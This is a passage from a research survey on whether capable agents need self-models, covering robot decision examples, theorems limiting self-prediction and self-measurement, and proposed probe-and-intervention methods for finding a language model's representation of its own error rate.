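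As for the objection about planning, the robot does not need to know in advance whether it will recharge later, because it can work backwards. To make two deliveries without going flat, it first works out that recharging is the best action on a low battery, and then concludes that fetching now is safe. If the robot always does what is best, the first step also correctly predicts its own later choice, but the robot derived it from the transition function and the goal alone.

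Other designs do use self-prediction. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) discusses Self-AIXI, a theoretical agent that replaces a computationally demanding search through possible plans with a self-model and an environment model. Roughly, it estimates how well each action would turn out if it then behaved as its self-model predicts. The theorems do not show that self-prediction is the only way to choose actions.

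This also weakens Nayebi's reply to the commenter. An agent could not plan if it lost access to the transition function, but it might still work backwards from its goal after losing the ability to reflect on itself. Whether blocking self-reflection would damage a real system depends on how that system plans.

### Abilities

Working backwards is safe only for a robot that will carry out its plan. A robot that tends to forget to recharge would benefit from knowing that about itself. An example from Richens and colleagues seems to require this kind of knowledge. Their maintenance robot must either repair a machine or alert an engineer, and they note that alerting the engineer is better if the repair is difficult.

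However, they measure failure against the best possible policy, so "difficult" means difficult for that policy. Suppose the robot has only one chance, and the best policy would repair the machine with probability 0.9. This robot is careless and would complete the repair with probability 0.6, but it could find an engineer with probability 0.8. Relative to the best policy, its failure rate is 0.33 if it attempts the repair and 0.11 if it looks for the engineer, so it would gain a lot from knowing that it is careless.

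But if the theorem requires a failure rate of at most 0.15, it doesn't apply to this robot. Repairing the machine is one of the goals the agent must be competent at, so every agent the theorem covers can repair it with probability at least 0.765. As the permitted failure rate approaches zero, the agent's success rate approaches the best possible one. The environment alone therefore determines what a perfect agent can do, and such an agent has no errors to know about.

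An imperfect agent has its own error rate, but the goals in the proof don't test whether it knows that rate. They concern how often a fetch leaves the battery flat, which doesn't depend on how skilfully the robot plans. These conclusions follow from the definition of competence, though Richens and colleagues don't draw them.

### Internal states

According to Nayebi's post, an agent that handles a mixture of tasks must develop lasting variables that "track its internal state across tasks". The paper's corresponding result, on regime tracking, concerns hidden conditions such as whether the charger has power. A variable that tracks this condition is inside the robot but carries information about the charger. A robot can have such a variable without any record of its own confidence, attention or reasoning.

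The result doesn't extend to a condition inside the agent that affects only its choices, such as an overheated processor that makes the robot choose badly. In the paper's tests with hidden states, a fixed sequence of actions follows the bet, whatever the robot would have chosen. The overheated processor may therefore lead the robot to place a worse bet, but it can't change which bet is best. If the heat also made the arm shake, it could change the outcome, but it would then count as part of the environment in the theorem.

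Therefore, none of these tests can show that an agent must know how it makes its own choices. We can get such a result only if the agent carries out the task itself.

### When an agent must encode its own success rate

A robot that recharges when necessary is certain to make three deliveries without running out of battery, but the earlier robot, whose program never has it recharge, succeeds with probability 0.724. Before starting, the earlier robot can hand the task to a helper who succeeds with probability λ. The robot knows λ, which takes ten values from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.1.

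Let σ be the robot's own chance of success if it attempts the task. We now measure regret against the best decision for a robot with this σ, so the best achievable value is the larger of σ and λ. The earlier theorems measured regret against the best possible policy. Under that measure, the robot would have to get rid of its flaw to bring its regret to zero, and judging the flaw correctly would not be enough.

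The rest is an inference from Nayebi's theorem on bets at different odds, and does not appear in the paper. The proof of that theorem uses only the test's probability of success, the odds, and how often the agent chooses the test over the lottery. We can therefore substitute σ for the test's probability, as long as σ stays the same whatever the helper's odds are. If σ̂ is the share of the K offers at which the robot attempts the task, and δ is its average regret, then

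(σ̂ − σ)² ≤ 2δ + 1/(4K²).

| How the robot decides | Offers at which it attempts the task | Recovered success rate | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| uses its true rate, 0.724 | 7 of 10 | 0.7 | 0 |
| acts as if its rate were 0.9 | 9 of 10 | 0.9 | 0.018 |
| assumes it will follow the best plan | 10 of 10 | 1.0 | 0.042 |
| always hands over | 0 of 10 | 0 | 0.362 |

The robot in the third row may have a perfect model of the world. Its transition table correctly implies that three deliveries are certain to succeed if it recharges when necessary, so it always attempts the task. It still makes the wrong decision whenever the helper's chance is above 0.724, because it doesn't account for its own flaw.

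A second robot with the same body and transition table, but a program that does recharge, should attempt the task at all ten offers. No rule based on the transition table alone can be best for both robots. Information about σ becomes inaccurate when someone replaces the program, so it passes the test that the transition table failed. In this case, low regret requires the policy to encode a fact about the agent.

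However, an agent can encode it somewhat inaccurately and still have low regret. The robot that takes its success rate to be 0.9 has an average regret of only 0.018. If we know only that average regret is at most 0.01, the formula allows an error of up to 0.15. The odds also have to vary, as they did for the coin of unknown bias.

The robot needn't have much of a self-model either. For this one task, its maker could install a rule to hand over whenever λ is above 0.724. If the number of deliveries varies, the robot needs more cut-offs, because its success rate is 1 for one delivery, 0.88 for two and about 0.57 for four. If its program improves with practice, it also needs a memory that tracks the improvement, such as a running tally of past successes and failures. It could keep that tally without any information about how its battery works. So an agent can have either a world model or this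 kind of self-model without the other.

Language models face similar decisions when they choose whether to take on a task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that every model they tested was overconfident, although their decisions were roughly rational given their estimates. These models correspond to the robot in the table that acts as if its rate were 0.9.

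σ must stay the same whatever the odds, which rules out many bets on future choices. Suppose the robot can bet that it will recharge the next time its battery is low. If it is free to recharge, it can place the bet and then recharge to win it. An observer learns from the bet what the robot has decided to do, but the robot need not have predicted anything.

### Does the agent know that the information is about itself?

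Suppose the reckless robot is called A, the one that recharges is called B, and both store the same list of success rates. The first line gives A's rate for three deliveries, which is 0.724, and the second gives B's, which is 1. An engineer can wire A to read the first line and B to read the second. Both robots will then decide perfectly, and each robot's policy will encode its own success rate. But neither robot has to represent the robot on its line as itself, because the wiring already leads it to the right line.

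This solution fails if the engineer must install identical decision software in both robots. The software then has to detect which robot it is controlling, perhaps by reading a letter painted on the chassis. This information functions partly like the word "I", because it links a line in the list to the robot that is about to act. A theorem could show that an agent must have such information, but only by assuming that the agent does well when its identity varies and affects the best decision. The attempt-or-hand-over result does not assume this.

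*From Prediction to Self* (2026) reports a similar gap in small neural networks, where a system can use its own action to improve its predictions without encoding that action as a readable state. The paper measures "agency gain", the improvement in a model's prediction accuracy when it is given the system's action. Nayebi's argument gives good reason to expect an agency gain in any capable agent, since different actions usually have different results.

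But *From Prediction to Self* sets a higher standard for self-representation. An internal state must improve predictions of what the system causes, be readable by a linear probe, and be maintained by the system's own dynamics. A world model that receives each action as an input and then discards it would meet at most the first condition.

*No Selves, No Consciousness* (Bennett, 2026) comes closer to proving that an agent must distinguish itself from everything else. One of its theorems shows that if an agent can do better by treating events it caused differently from events it only observed, even when the two look the same, it can get this benefit only if its internal state records which kind of event occurred. Bennett calls this record an intervention tag and treats it as the basis of a "first-order self".

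Suppose an electrician presses a button beside a charger only after restoring the charger's power. A robot sometimes presses the button by accident, which doesn't affect the power. The robot's camera shows a pressed button in both cases. If the electrician pressed it, the charger works, and if the robot did, the charger works with probability 0.5. The robot can instead drive to a backup charger that works with probability 0.75. If the two cases are equally common, a robot that remembers whether it pressed the button can reach a working charger with probability 0.875, while one that doesn't remember can do no better than 0.75.

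The robot therefore needs one bit of information about its own past action, but that bit need not distinguish the robot from everyone else. If visitors also bump into the button, their presses are as uninformative as the robot's, so the best memory groups the two together. The robot has to remember whether the press was a sign of power. This doesn't contradict Bennett's theorem, which assumes that the difference between self-caused and observed events matters. But it shows that the theorem's conclusion depends heavily on that assumption, and that a record of one's own actions may be a record of which evidence to trust.

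### Does robust agency need a self?

The forum essay introduced at the outset defends this claim, starting from the premise that an agent's surroundings are hostile. Its author concedes that a system that plays only one game may manage without a self, but expects general systems to need one. Opponents try to predict what an agent will do, so it has to stay ahead of them. Thinking also takes time and energy, and the author argues that some "I" must spend them and weigh them against the benefits. Finally, living things need goals, which the essay traces to their drive to maintain themselves.

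The argument from opponents is weaker than it looks. Suppose two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. A player who tosses the coin fairly needs no self-model to win half the time on average, even against an opponent who knows everything about the player except how the coin will land. To win more often, the player has to predict the opponent, whose choice may depend on what they expect the player to do.

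*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a mathematical framework for such situations. Its embedded agents predict their own behaviour along with everything else, which helps them anticipate what other agents will believe about them. This is a good reason to build a self-model, but it does not prove that every successful agent has one. For example, if an opponent learns only from the agent's past moves, the agent can treat the opponent's memory as part of the environment and use it to predict the opponent's reactions.

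The essay's point about the time spent thinking is better. An agent that must decide whether to act now or think for longer faces a choice much like that of the robot that can attempt a task or hand it over. A fixed time limit is enough if the deadlines and stakes never change, but if they vary widely, an agent with low regret probably has to encode how much its own answers improve with further thought. That would be information about its internal processing, though nobody has proved a theorem for this case.

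The argument from self-maintenance doesn't show that a system needs a self-model, because under the theorem of Virgo and colleagues, a system can regulate its own internal variables while all its beliefs are about its environment. The essay also uses "self" to mean a process of self-production, not information.

Bennett also argues that communication and trust require more elaborate selves. In one theorem, a speaker has to send one bit to a listener who may reverse it. The speaker can first send a test signal and see how the listener interprets it. A speaker that can adjust to the response can succeed every time, while one that can't adjust succeeds at most half the time. Bennett also simulated a version with more symbols and many possible ways of decoding them. With two test signals, a speaker that chose its tests to learn as much as possible succeeded 93 per cent of the time, compared with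 19 per cent for a speaker that ignored the responses.

Bennett concludes that the speaker needs a "second-order self", a model of how the listener interprets the speaker. But in the simple game, the speaker only has to remember whether the listener reverses signals, which is information about the listener. Whether it also counts as a self depends on Bennett's definitions.

The theorem about trust raises a similar problem. An agent that would gain by betraying its partner can't win the partner's trust without a way to commit itself. It can win that trust if it can remove its option to betray by accepting a small loss. According to Bennett, making this commitment requires a "third-order self", which binds the agent's future self. But a bank can also remove a future option by putting a time lock on its safe, and the lock contains no model of the bank. An agent that decides when to commit itself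 may need more than such a lock, but the game doesn't show how much more. Bennett presents these results as part of a programme for measuring consciousness and says they are not sufficient conditions for experience.

Some philosophers make a different claim, that a rational agent must be able to think of itself as "I". Roelofs argues against this in *Rational Agency without Self-Knowledge* (2017). A dog can look for food because it wants some and thinks there is some nearby, without thinking of itself as the one looking. Roelofs accepts that adult humans are agents in a more demanding sense, but argues that even this kind of agency is possible without thinking of oneself as "I". In the main example, a couple become so closely connected that they think only as "we" and treat their two bodies much as other people treat their limbs.

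Roelofs replaces "I" with another first-person concept, so the couple still know a great deal about themselves as a pair. The argument also does not show whether a rational agent could do without all self-representation, including kinds that involve no concepts.

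## Can an agent hold a complete model of itself?

A robot that only needs to know how often it fails can store that as a single number, but a complete self-model would contain far more. Demski and Garrabrant point out in *Embedded Agency* that an agent is part of its environment, so a fully detailed model of that environment would have to include a fully detailed model of the agent. That self-model would be as big as the agent, which "can't fit inside its own head".

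An exact description can be much smaller than the thing it describes, so size alone doesn't settle whether an agent can hold a complete model of itself. Demski and Garrabrant allow that a small agent might know the true laws of physics and the starting conditions of its world, and lack only the ability to work out most of the consequences. The answer depends on whether a complete self-model has to contain the agent's program, its next action or its exact present state.

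### A program that has its own code

In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved that a program can obtain its own complete code and use it in any calculation, a result called the second recursion theorem. He stated and proved it in two lines of a short note, as Moschovakis recounts in *Kleene’s Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* (2010).

A program can't contain a full literal copy of its own text alongside other code, because it would have to be longer than itself. The construction in Hadzilacos's *Recursion Theorem* (2025) avoids this problem by using one piece of text twice. Let B be a program that takes the text of any program M and outputs the text of a new program, "print the text of M, then run M on it". Let A be a program that prints the text of B. The full program, "A, then B", runs A and passes its output to B. Since B receives its own text, it outputs "print the text of B, then run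 B on it". A is the program that prints the text of B, so this output is the text of the full program.

To do something with the code besides printing it, add a third part, T. A now prints the text of "B, then T", B turns this into the text of the whole program, and T receives that text along with any other input x. In general, for every program T with two inputs, there is a program R such that

R(x) = T(code of R, x) for every x.

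For example, Hadzilacos describes a program that calculates the factorial of x by obtaining its own code, running it on x − 1 and multiplying the result by x.

The battery robot could use the same method to run its own program on an imaginary reading of "low" and find that it would recharge. But the factorial program finishes only because each run uses a smaller number. If the robot always ran its own program on the current reading before acting, each run would start another, and the robot would never act. An agent can therefore have its complete code without being able to work out its next action.

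If computers can reproduce any physical process (a version of the physical Church–Turing thesis), the theorem also implies that we might be living in a simulation that we are running ourselves, as Wolpert (2025) proves in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*. A computer could simulate a universe that includes that same computer without contradiction.

### A prediction that makes itself false

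Suppose the robot reads a prediction of its next action before it acts. If it can only fetch or recharge, it could react in four ways.

| Robot | After reading "fetch" | After reading "recharge" | Correct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| always fetches | fetches | fetches | "fetch" |
| always recharges | recharges | recharges | "recharge" |
| obeys | fetches | recharges | either |
| defies | recharges | fetches | none |

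Any prediction of its own behavior that the defiant robot reads will be false, no matter how much computing power went into it, and even if the robot made the prediction itself.

A similar argument shows that no program can predict the actions of every robot. Suppose a program P could take any robot's code and always correctly predict the robot's next action.

1. By the recursion theorem, we can write a robot program that obtains its own code.
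2. This program runs P on that code and gets either "fetch" or "recharge".
3. The robot then takes the other action.
4. P was therefore wrong about this robot, which contradicts the assumption.

*Uncomputability and free will* (2012) uses this argument to conclude that no self-predicting program can be arbitrarily powerful. But P fails only on robots that can consult it and act on the result. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) points out that an outsider could seal a prediction in an envelope and let the agent open it after acting, so the paradox doesn't make agents unpredictable to others. The paradox also doesn't prevent a robot that always recharges when its battery is low from predicting that it will recharge.

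*Free agency and determinism* (2021) discusses the physicist Seth Lloyd's related claim that a decision-maker cannot in general know what it will decide without a process at least as involved as making the decision. The claim allows exceptions, such as a robot that spends an hour calculating whether to recharge and always decides to. It could predict its next decision instantly from its records.

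### Exact states and infallible answers

*The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (Breuer, 1995) proves that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The theorem covers classical and quantum systems, whether deterministic or stochastic.

Counting states shows the difficulty for a machine with finitely many of them. Suppose a robot consists of an 8-bit memory and a battery with three levels. The memory has 256 possible states and the whole robot has 3 × 256 = 768, so the memory can't have a different state for each state of the robot. More memory doesn't help, because each extra bit doubles both numbers. This argument assumes that the battery can be at any level whatever the memory contains. If a perfect gauge ensured that the memory always recorded the current battery level, some of the 768 combinations would never occur.

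The recursion theorem doesn't conflict with this limit. A program that prints its own code has to describe only one program, whereas a complete self-measurement would have to tell apart every state the robot could be in. The limit also allows partial self-measurement, since two bits are enough to record the battery level.

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proves a different limit, which concerns infallible answers. Wolpert treats anything that observes, predicts or remembers as a device with a setup and a yes-or-no conclusion. If u is a possible history of the whole universe, X(u) is the device's setup in that history and Y(u) is its conclusion. The device infers a quantity Γ if, for each possible value γ, it has a setup x such that

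whenever X(u) = x, Y(u) is "yes" exactly when Γ(u) = γ.

Suppose the robot shows its conclusion with a lamp, which is on for "yes" and off for "no". To infer its own conclusion, the robot would need a setup that always gives the right answer to "is the lamp off?" But if the lamp is on, the robot is answering "yes", which is wrong, and if the lamp is off, it is answering "no", which is also wrong. So no device can infer its own conclusion. The proof doesn't depend on the laws of physics or on the device's computing power.

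Two devices can't avoid the limit by monitoring each other. Suppose robots A and B could each infer the state of the other's lamp. We could set up A to answer "is B's lamp on?" and B to answer "is A's lamp off?" A's lamp would then have to match B's, but B's would have to differ from A's, which is a contradiction. The proof assumes that any setup of one device can occur together with any setup of the other, and Wolpert notes that devices without this independence can infer each other. The theorem implies that two independent parts of a single agent could not both monitor each other infallibly, though Wolpert doesn't apply it to that case.

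This standard is very strict, because the device must be right in every possible history consistent with its setup. Wolpert grants that the limits often don't matter in practice, since we usually want to know about particular quantities, and for any one quantity some possible device can infer it. A robot could judge its gripper and battery perfectly and still be unable to answer the question about its lamp.

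### Randomising where the contradiction would be

Defiance can be a sensible strategy. In the coin game described earlier, the player who wins when the coins differ benefits from defying any prediction the other player acts on. If both players are deterministic programs that know each other's code, they can't both predict each other correctly. If each tries to predict the other by running its code, neither ever finishes.

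Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, resolve the contradiction with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program could always answer. Each question names a machine M, which outputs 0 or 1, and a probability p. The oracle follows three rules:

- If M outputs 1 with probability above p, it answers "yes".
- If M outputs 1 with probability below p, it answers "no".
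- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

The oracle is reflective because M can consult the same oracle, even about itself. Suppose the defiant robot asks whether it will fetch with probability above one half, and fetches only if the answer is "no". If the probability were above one half, the oracle would always answer "yes" and the robot would never fetch. If it were below one half, the oracle would always answer "no" and the robot would always fetch. To be consistent, the oracle must answer "yes" with probability one half, so the robot fetches with probability one half.

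The robot can now learn its own tendencies. If it asks the oracle about a probability of 0.49, the answer is "yes", and for 0.51 it is "no". But it can't learn in advance which action it will take, because the oracle randomises afresh each time.

Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that an oracle can satisfy these rules for all machines at once. They also show that agents that use the oracle to choose their best actions play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In the coin game, each player shows heads half the time.

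However, no ordinary program can do the oracle's job. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, which means that a program can produce a series of estimates that converge on the right probabilities, but it can't always determine when an estimate is close enough. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* adds that other reflective oracles are not limit computable, and that it is hard to justify the assumption that all players share the same oracle. Demski and Garrabrant object that agents built on these oracles need unlimited processing power and know every consequence of their beliefs.

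Much of this difficulty comes from requiring answers about every machine. Fallenstein and colleagues show that if a finite set of machines makes a limited number of queries, all about one another, one can compute consistent answers by finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary finite game.

### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideally intelligent agent, considers every environment that a program could generate. But no program can compute AIXI's behaviour, so AIXI never considers an environment that contains an agent like itself. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies a variant that predicts its own actions together with its observations. This variant's hypotheses don't include its own behaviour either, and it fails to learn some sequences of actions and observations.

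*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes agents whose hypotheses are about whole universes, including the agent itself. After a history h, the agent's self-model gives the probability of its next action, ρ(a | h), and its environment model gives the probability of what it observes after that action, ρ(e | h, a). If the agent initially gives the true universe a positive probability, its predictions converge on the true probabilities.

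That condition is hard to meet because the true universe includes the agent, and the agent's behaviour depends on which hypotheses it considers. The paper meets the condition with reflective oracles, and separately with a new kind of predictor whose hypotheses include programs that can query it.

Such an agent can learn about others by observing itself. As an invented example, suppose a robot believes that it and another robot run the same program, which is equally likely to be careful or hasty. At a narrow doorway, a careful robot gives way with probability 0.9 and a hasty one with probability 0.2. Before acting, the robot expects the other to give way with probability 0.55. If it then observes itself giving way, the probability that both are careful rises to 0.82, and it expects the other to give way with probability 0.77. The paper uses the same kind of reasoning to explain how identical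 agents could cooperate, each treating its own choice as evidence about the other's. Under causal decision theory, this isn't a reason to cooperate, because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's.

Too much certainty about its own actions can also make planning harder for an agent. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an agent choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. If the agent is certain that it will take the $5, it gives taking the $10 a probability of zero, and calculating what would happen if it took the $10 means dividing by zero.

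An agent that knows its own code and reasons by proof can even end up taking $5 when it could have taken $10. Suppose it takes the $5 if it proves that taking the $5 yields $5 and taking the $10 yields nothing. If it found such a proof, it would take the $5, and the claim about the $10 would be true only because the agent never takes the $10. So a proof of the claim would make the claim true, and the agent can prove this from its own code. By Löb's theorem, if one can prove that a proof of a claim would make the claim true, one can prove the claim. Given enough time, the agent therefore finds the proof and takes the $5.

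*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* avoids dividing by zero by assuming a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that the agent gives every possible action a nonzero probability. Demski and Garrabrant warn that a little uncertainty may not be enough. If a robot expects to turn right only when a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits, it may avoid turning right because it associates that choice with being broken. It could form more realistic expectations by occasionally trying each action.

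### Does a capable agent need a complete self-model?

None of these results derives a self-model from the assumption that an agent performs well. The recursion theorem applies even to a program that prints its own code and does nothing else. The battery robot can follow the best policy without any access to its own code. The embedded agents predict their own actions only because their designers defined them that way.

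The limits also allow many useful self-models. The reckless robot, for example, can know its own success rate without knowing its exact state or predicting its next action.

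## What do the theorems tell someone searching a trained model for a self-representation?

A model's error rate is a single number, so researchers could reasonably search a trained model for a record of it. The theorems offer less guidance for this search than one might expect, because most constrain an agent's behavior, not its internal workings.

### From choices to mechanisms

Like the robot that stored a list of correct first actions, a vast lookup table could satisfy the theorem of Richens and colleagues. We therefore can't infer from the theorem where a model is stored, in what format, or whether a separate component stores it. Harwood and colleagues state the same limit for their own result. Whatever produced the table's entries may have used a model, but searching the table wouldn't reveal it.

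LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem* names the question of whether systems that behave like agents must have an agent-like structure inside. Behaviour alone can't answer it, but behaviour plus a further assumption can sometimes narrow the possibilities.

One such assumption is limited memory. The forum post *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* calculates the size of the smallest table that could answer N different questions. By its formula, if half the answers are "yes" and half are "no", the table needs at least

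N(log₂ 2N + 2) bits.

A lookup table for 1,000 questions takes about 13,000 bits, so a shorter program that answers them all correctly must do something other than look up each question. But a network with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each holds 112 billion bits, and ruling out a table of that size would take more than 3 billion questions. A program could also sort the questions into a few categories and use a table only for the categories. These questions have only two different answers, and the discussion below the post concludes that ruling out this kind of table depends on the number of different answers.

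If a memory keeps only what its tasks require, the results of Wentworth and Nayebi determine which histories it distinguishes, but not how it encodes them. Suppose a network must remember whether it is reliable on a topic and whether the next question will be in French. It could use one unit that is on for French, and another that is on when the two facts are both true or both false. This memory is as small as possible, but a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, can't reliably read the network's reliability from it, because it gets at most three of the four combinations right.

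Generalisation from limited data can exclude this arrangement. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) consider linear readouts that learn from only some combinations of two-valued facts. They require each readout to work on all the combinations, and to give the same probabilities whichever permitted combinations it learned from. Under standard training, the activations must then be a sum of contributions, one for each fact, along perpendicular directions.

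This comes closest to predicting a format, but it assumes that the readouts are linear and applies only to facts that they must report. In trained image models, a sum of this kind accounted for roughly 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in the relevant activations, compared with 12 to 42 per cent for a random baseline. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) derives a kind of minimality from generalisation instead of assuming it. Its main theorem, whose proof is machine-checked, shows that a network provably handles unseen combinations only if its structure matches the task's and each component keeps just the information the training data require.

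Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, add the assumption that training finds the simplest solution, because a solution built on a shared representation can perform exactly like one without any. On a single task, the solution without a representation is always at least as simple. But as the number of tasks grows without limit, and if simple tasks are more common than complex ones, the simplest solution recovers the hidden variables that generated the data, up to their order and sign. The paper doesn't discuss self-models. Its result would cover a network's own error rate only if that rate were one of those variables, and the rate plays no part in generating text that people wrote before the network existed.

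### Probes and interventions

Researchers usually start looking for what a network contains by training a probe on its activations, but a successful probe may have learned the answers by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed training the same kind of probe on a control task with random labels. Suppose a probe predicts from a network's activations whether the network will answer a question correctly. A control task could give each topic a fixed random label, which the probe can learn only by memorising each topic's label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. If it scores 85 per cent on the real labels and 80 per cent on the random ones, memorisation could explain most of its success.

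Selectivity can also mislead, because activations that clearly identify each topic make random labels easier to learn. By this measure, one method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) looked the least selective, although other tests suggested the opposite.

Richens and colleagues raise a problem that control tasks don't solve. Training a probe usually requires labels from the researcher, so it can be unclear whether the model is in the agent, in the probe, or in the two together. This is a particular problem for facts about the agent. Suppose a network's activations encode how obscure a topic is, but nothing about the network's performance. From a set of marked answers, a probe can learn that this network fails on obscure topics. It will then predict the network's errors on new topics and do much better on the real labels than on random ones, even though the link between obscurity and error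 is only in the probe.

An intervention tests whether the network uses the information. In activation patching, researchers replace some activations with their values from another input. For example, *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes an experiment on questions about whether one thing causes another. The experimenters replace a single number with its value from the reversed question and check whether the model's answer flips. In steering, researchers add a direction to the activations, often the difference between the average activations for two kinds of input.

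Richens and colleagues warn in a footnote that using interventions to show that an agent has a world model risks circular reasoning. The test changes the agent's activations and requires the agent to adapt its behaviour as if the world had changed in the way the new activations indicate. Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that adapts well to enough changes must have a causal model, so assuming that the agent will adapt already assumes that it has one.

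The warning is weaker if researchers observe the adaptation and conclude only that the network uses a particular variable. Richens and colleagues don't make this distinction. Researchers can still assume their conclusion by trying one direction after another until the network does what they hoped. They can avoid this by choosing the direction and predicting the size of its effect before the test.

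### A search for one error rate

Together, the theorems and these methods support a search that none of the papers describes in full. For example, a hypothetical language model might answer 40 per cent of chemistry questions correctly, an error rate of 0.6.

The researchers first define the fact precisely as the share of chemistry questions that the model gets wrong without tools. They exclude tools because the error rate depends on what counts as the model, and a search engine would lower it. The error rate also differs from the model's confidence in a particular answer, which might be based on the wording of the question, so the model must act on the error rate before seeing the question.

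They then need tasks that reward knowing this fact. They announce a chemistry question and let the model either answer it or pass it to a helper who is right with probability λ. As in the robot's choice between attempting and handing over, λ takes ten values from 0.05 to 0.95. The best policy is to answer at the four lowest values and pass at the rest. Suppose similar models get 70 per cent of chemistry questions right. A model that assumed it was typical would answer at the seven lowest values, with an average regret of 0.077. The tasks therefore reward knowing this model's own error rate, not just the rate for similar models.

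The researchers next measure regret on these tasks and recover the error rate from the model's choices. Suppose the model answers at the five lowest values of λ. Its only mistake is at λ = 0.45, so its average regret is about 0.011, and the recovered error rate is 0.5. At that level of regret, the formula for the robot guarantees that the recovered rate is within 0.16 of the true one, so the true rate can't be the typical 0.3. However, a model that answered whenever λ was below one half, whatever the topic, would make the same choices, so the researchers must repeat the test on topics where the model's error rate is different.

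Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) used a related design in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They told models to answer each question only if their confidence was above a threshold, which varied from 0 to 100 per cent.

If the model passes these tests, it makes sense to look inside it, but its activations need not contain an error rate. When the model reads "chemistry" and "0.65" together, its activations need only determine the choice "pass", and the error rate may exist only as a pattern across many such choices. The memory theorems require stored information when the topic comes before the offer and the model can't consult the topic again. Language models normally can, because their later processing has access to earlier words. Researchers could block that access except through the activations at one chosen position. If regret then stayed low, those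 activations would have to distinguish most topics that, by a wide margin, call for opposite choices.

Researchers could then train a probe on 150 topics and test whether it predicts the model's error rate on 50 others. If it does, they can shift the encoded error rate from 0.5 to 0.3, which should make the model answer at seven values of λ instead of five. The shift should not change how the model bets on another model's answers, because a direction that changed both behaviors might represent the topic's difficulty or a general willingness to take risks. The encoded error rate must also follow the true error rate from topic to topic, because a variable can influence whether a model answers without being a good guide to whether it is right, as the title of *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) suggests.

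The final comparison is with an outside observer. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates why this is needed with an experiment on sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. When asked to write a "crazy" sentence, a model generally reported a high temperature, whatever the actual setting. Another model could judge the temperature from the prompt and the sentence as well as the first model could. In the chemistry example, the observer sees the model's marked answers on the 150 topics and predicts its error rate on the other 50.

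Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found in *Masked by Consensus* that such comparisons can mislead. Two models often get the same questions right or wrong, so a probe trained on one model's activations can predict the other model's errors by predicting the first model's. Ashuach and colleagues therefore also tested their probes on only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

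If the observer does as well as the probe, the model may have only a general sense of which topics are hard, or it may have a self-model based on public evidence, just as a student can learn their error rate from an exam report. None of the theorems requires an agent's information about itself to be private.

### What would each result show?

If the model has low regret across topics and gives matching answers to the queries, its policy encodes its error rate. This is an implicit self-model, even if every later step fails. If the probe and the intervention also succeed, the model has a representation of its error rate. Beating the observer suggests that the model has access to information the observer lacks.

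Even then, the model may be unable to report the error rate. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) points out that a model can contain information about its errors, and sometimes use it, without being able to use it when assessing itself. Success also would not show that the model represents the error rate as its own or has any other kind of self-model.

The meaning of a negative result depends on where the search fails. High regret could mean that the model lacks the information or that it doesn't act on it. The wording of the task can affect whether it does. One of the models that Kumaran and colleagues tested declined fewer than 5 per cent of questions until the threshold reached 80 per cent, but it responded to the thresholds when the researchers rephrased the instructions.

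If regret is low but the probe finds nothing, the information may be in a format the probe can't read, or it may exist only as a pattern across choices. The second explanation is much weaker when access to the topic is blocked, so the failure is then mainly evidence that the probe is inadequate. If the probe succeeds but the intervention fails, the model may not use that information, or the researchers may have changed the wrong direction. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) notes that a direction that predicts whether an answer will be correct may not be the best one for steering.

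The theorems do not imply that a model has a self-representation just because it is generally competent. For example, on a chemistry exam with no penalty for wrong answers, the best policy is to attempt every question, regardless of error rate. A model could get every answer right without containing any information about how often it is wrong, so its score gives no reason to expect a search for that information to succeed.

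## What have searches for self-representations in trained models found?

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 looked for information that trained networks contain about themselves. Most asked language models about their own habits or internal states and checked the answers. The models often did better than chance, but none of the studies first established that the model's tasks rewarded the self-knowledge being tested.

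### World models, for comparison

Searches for world models have a longer record. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network known as Othello-GPT to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Its training data contained only lists of moves, not the board or the rules. Probes could nevertheless read the state of the board from the network's activations, and when the researchers edited the activations to encode a different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on that board. So the network represented the board in the strict sense, which requires that it use the information it encodes.

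Good prediction doesn't guarantee such a model. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted the planets' positions accurately. When they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its predictions did not follow Newton's law of gravitation. This fits the theorems, since extending a familiar orbit doesn't require knowing what force produces it.

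### Habits and preferences learned in training

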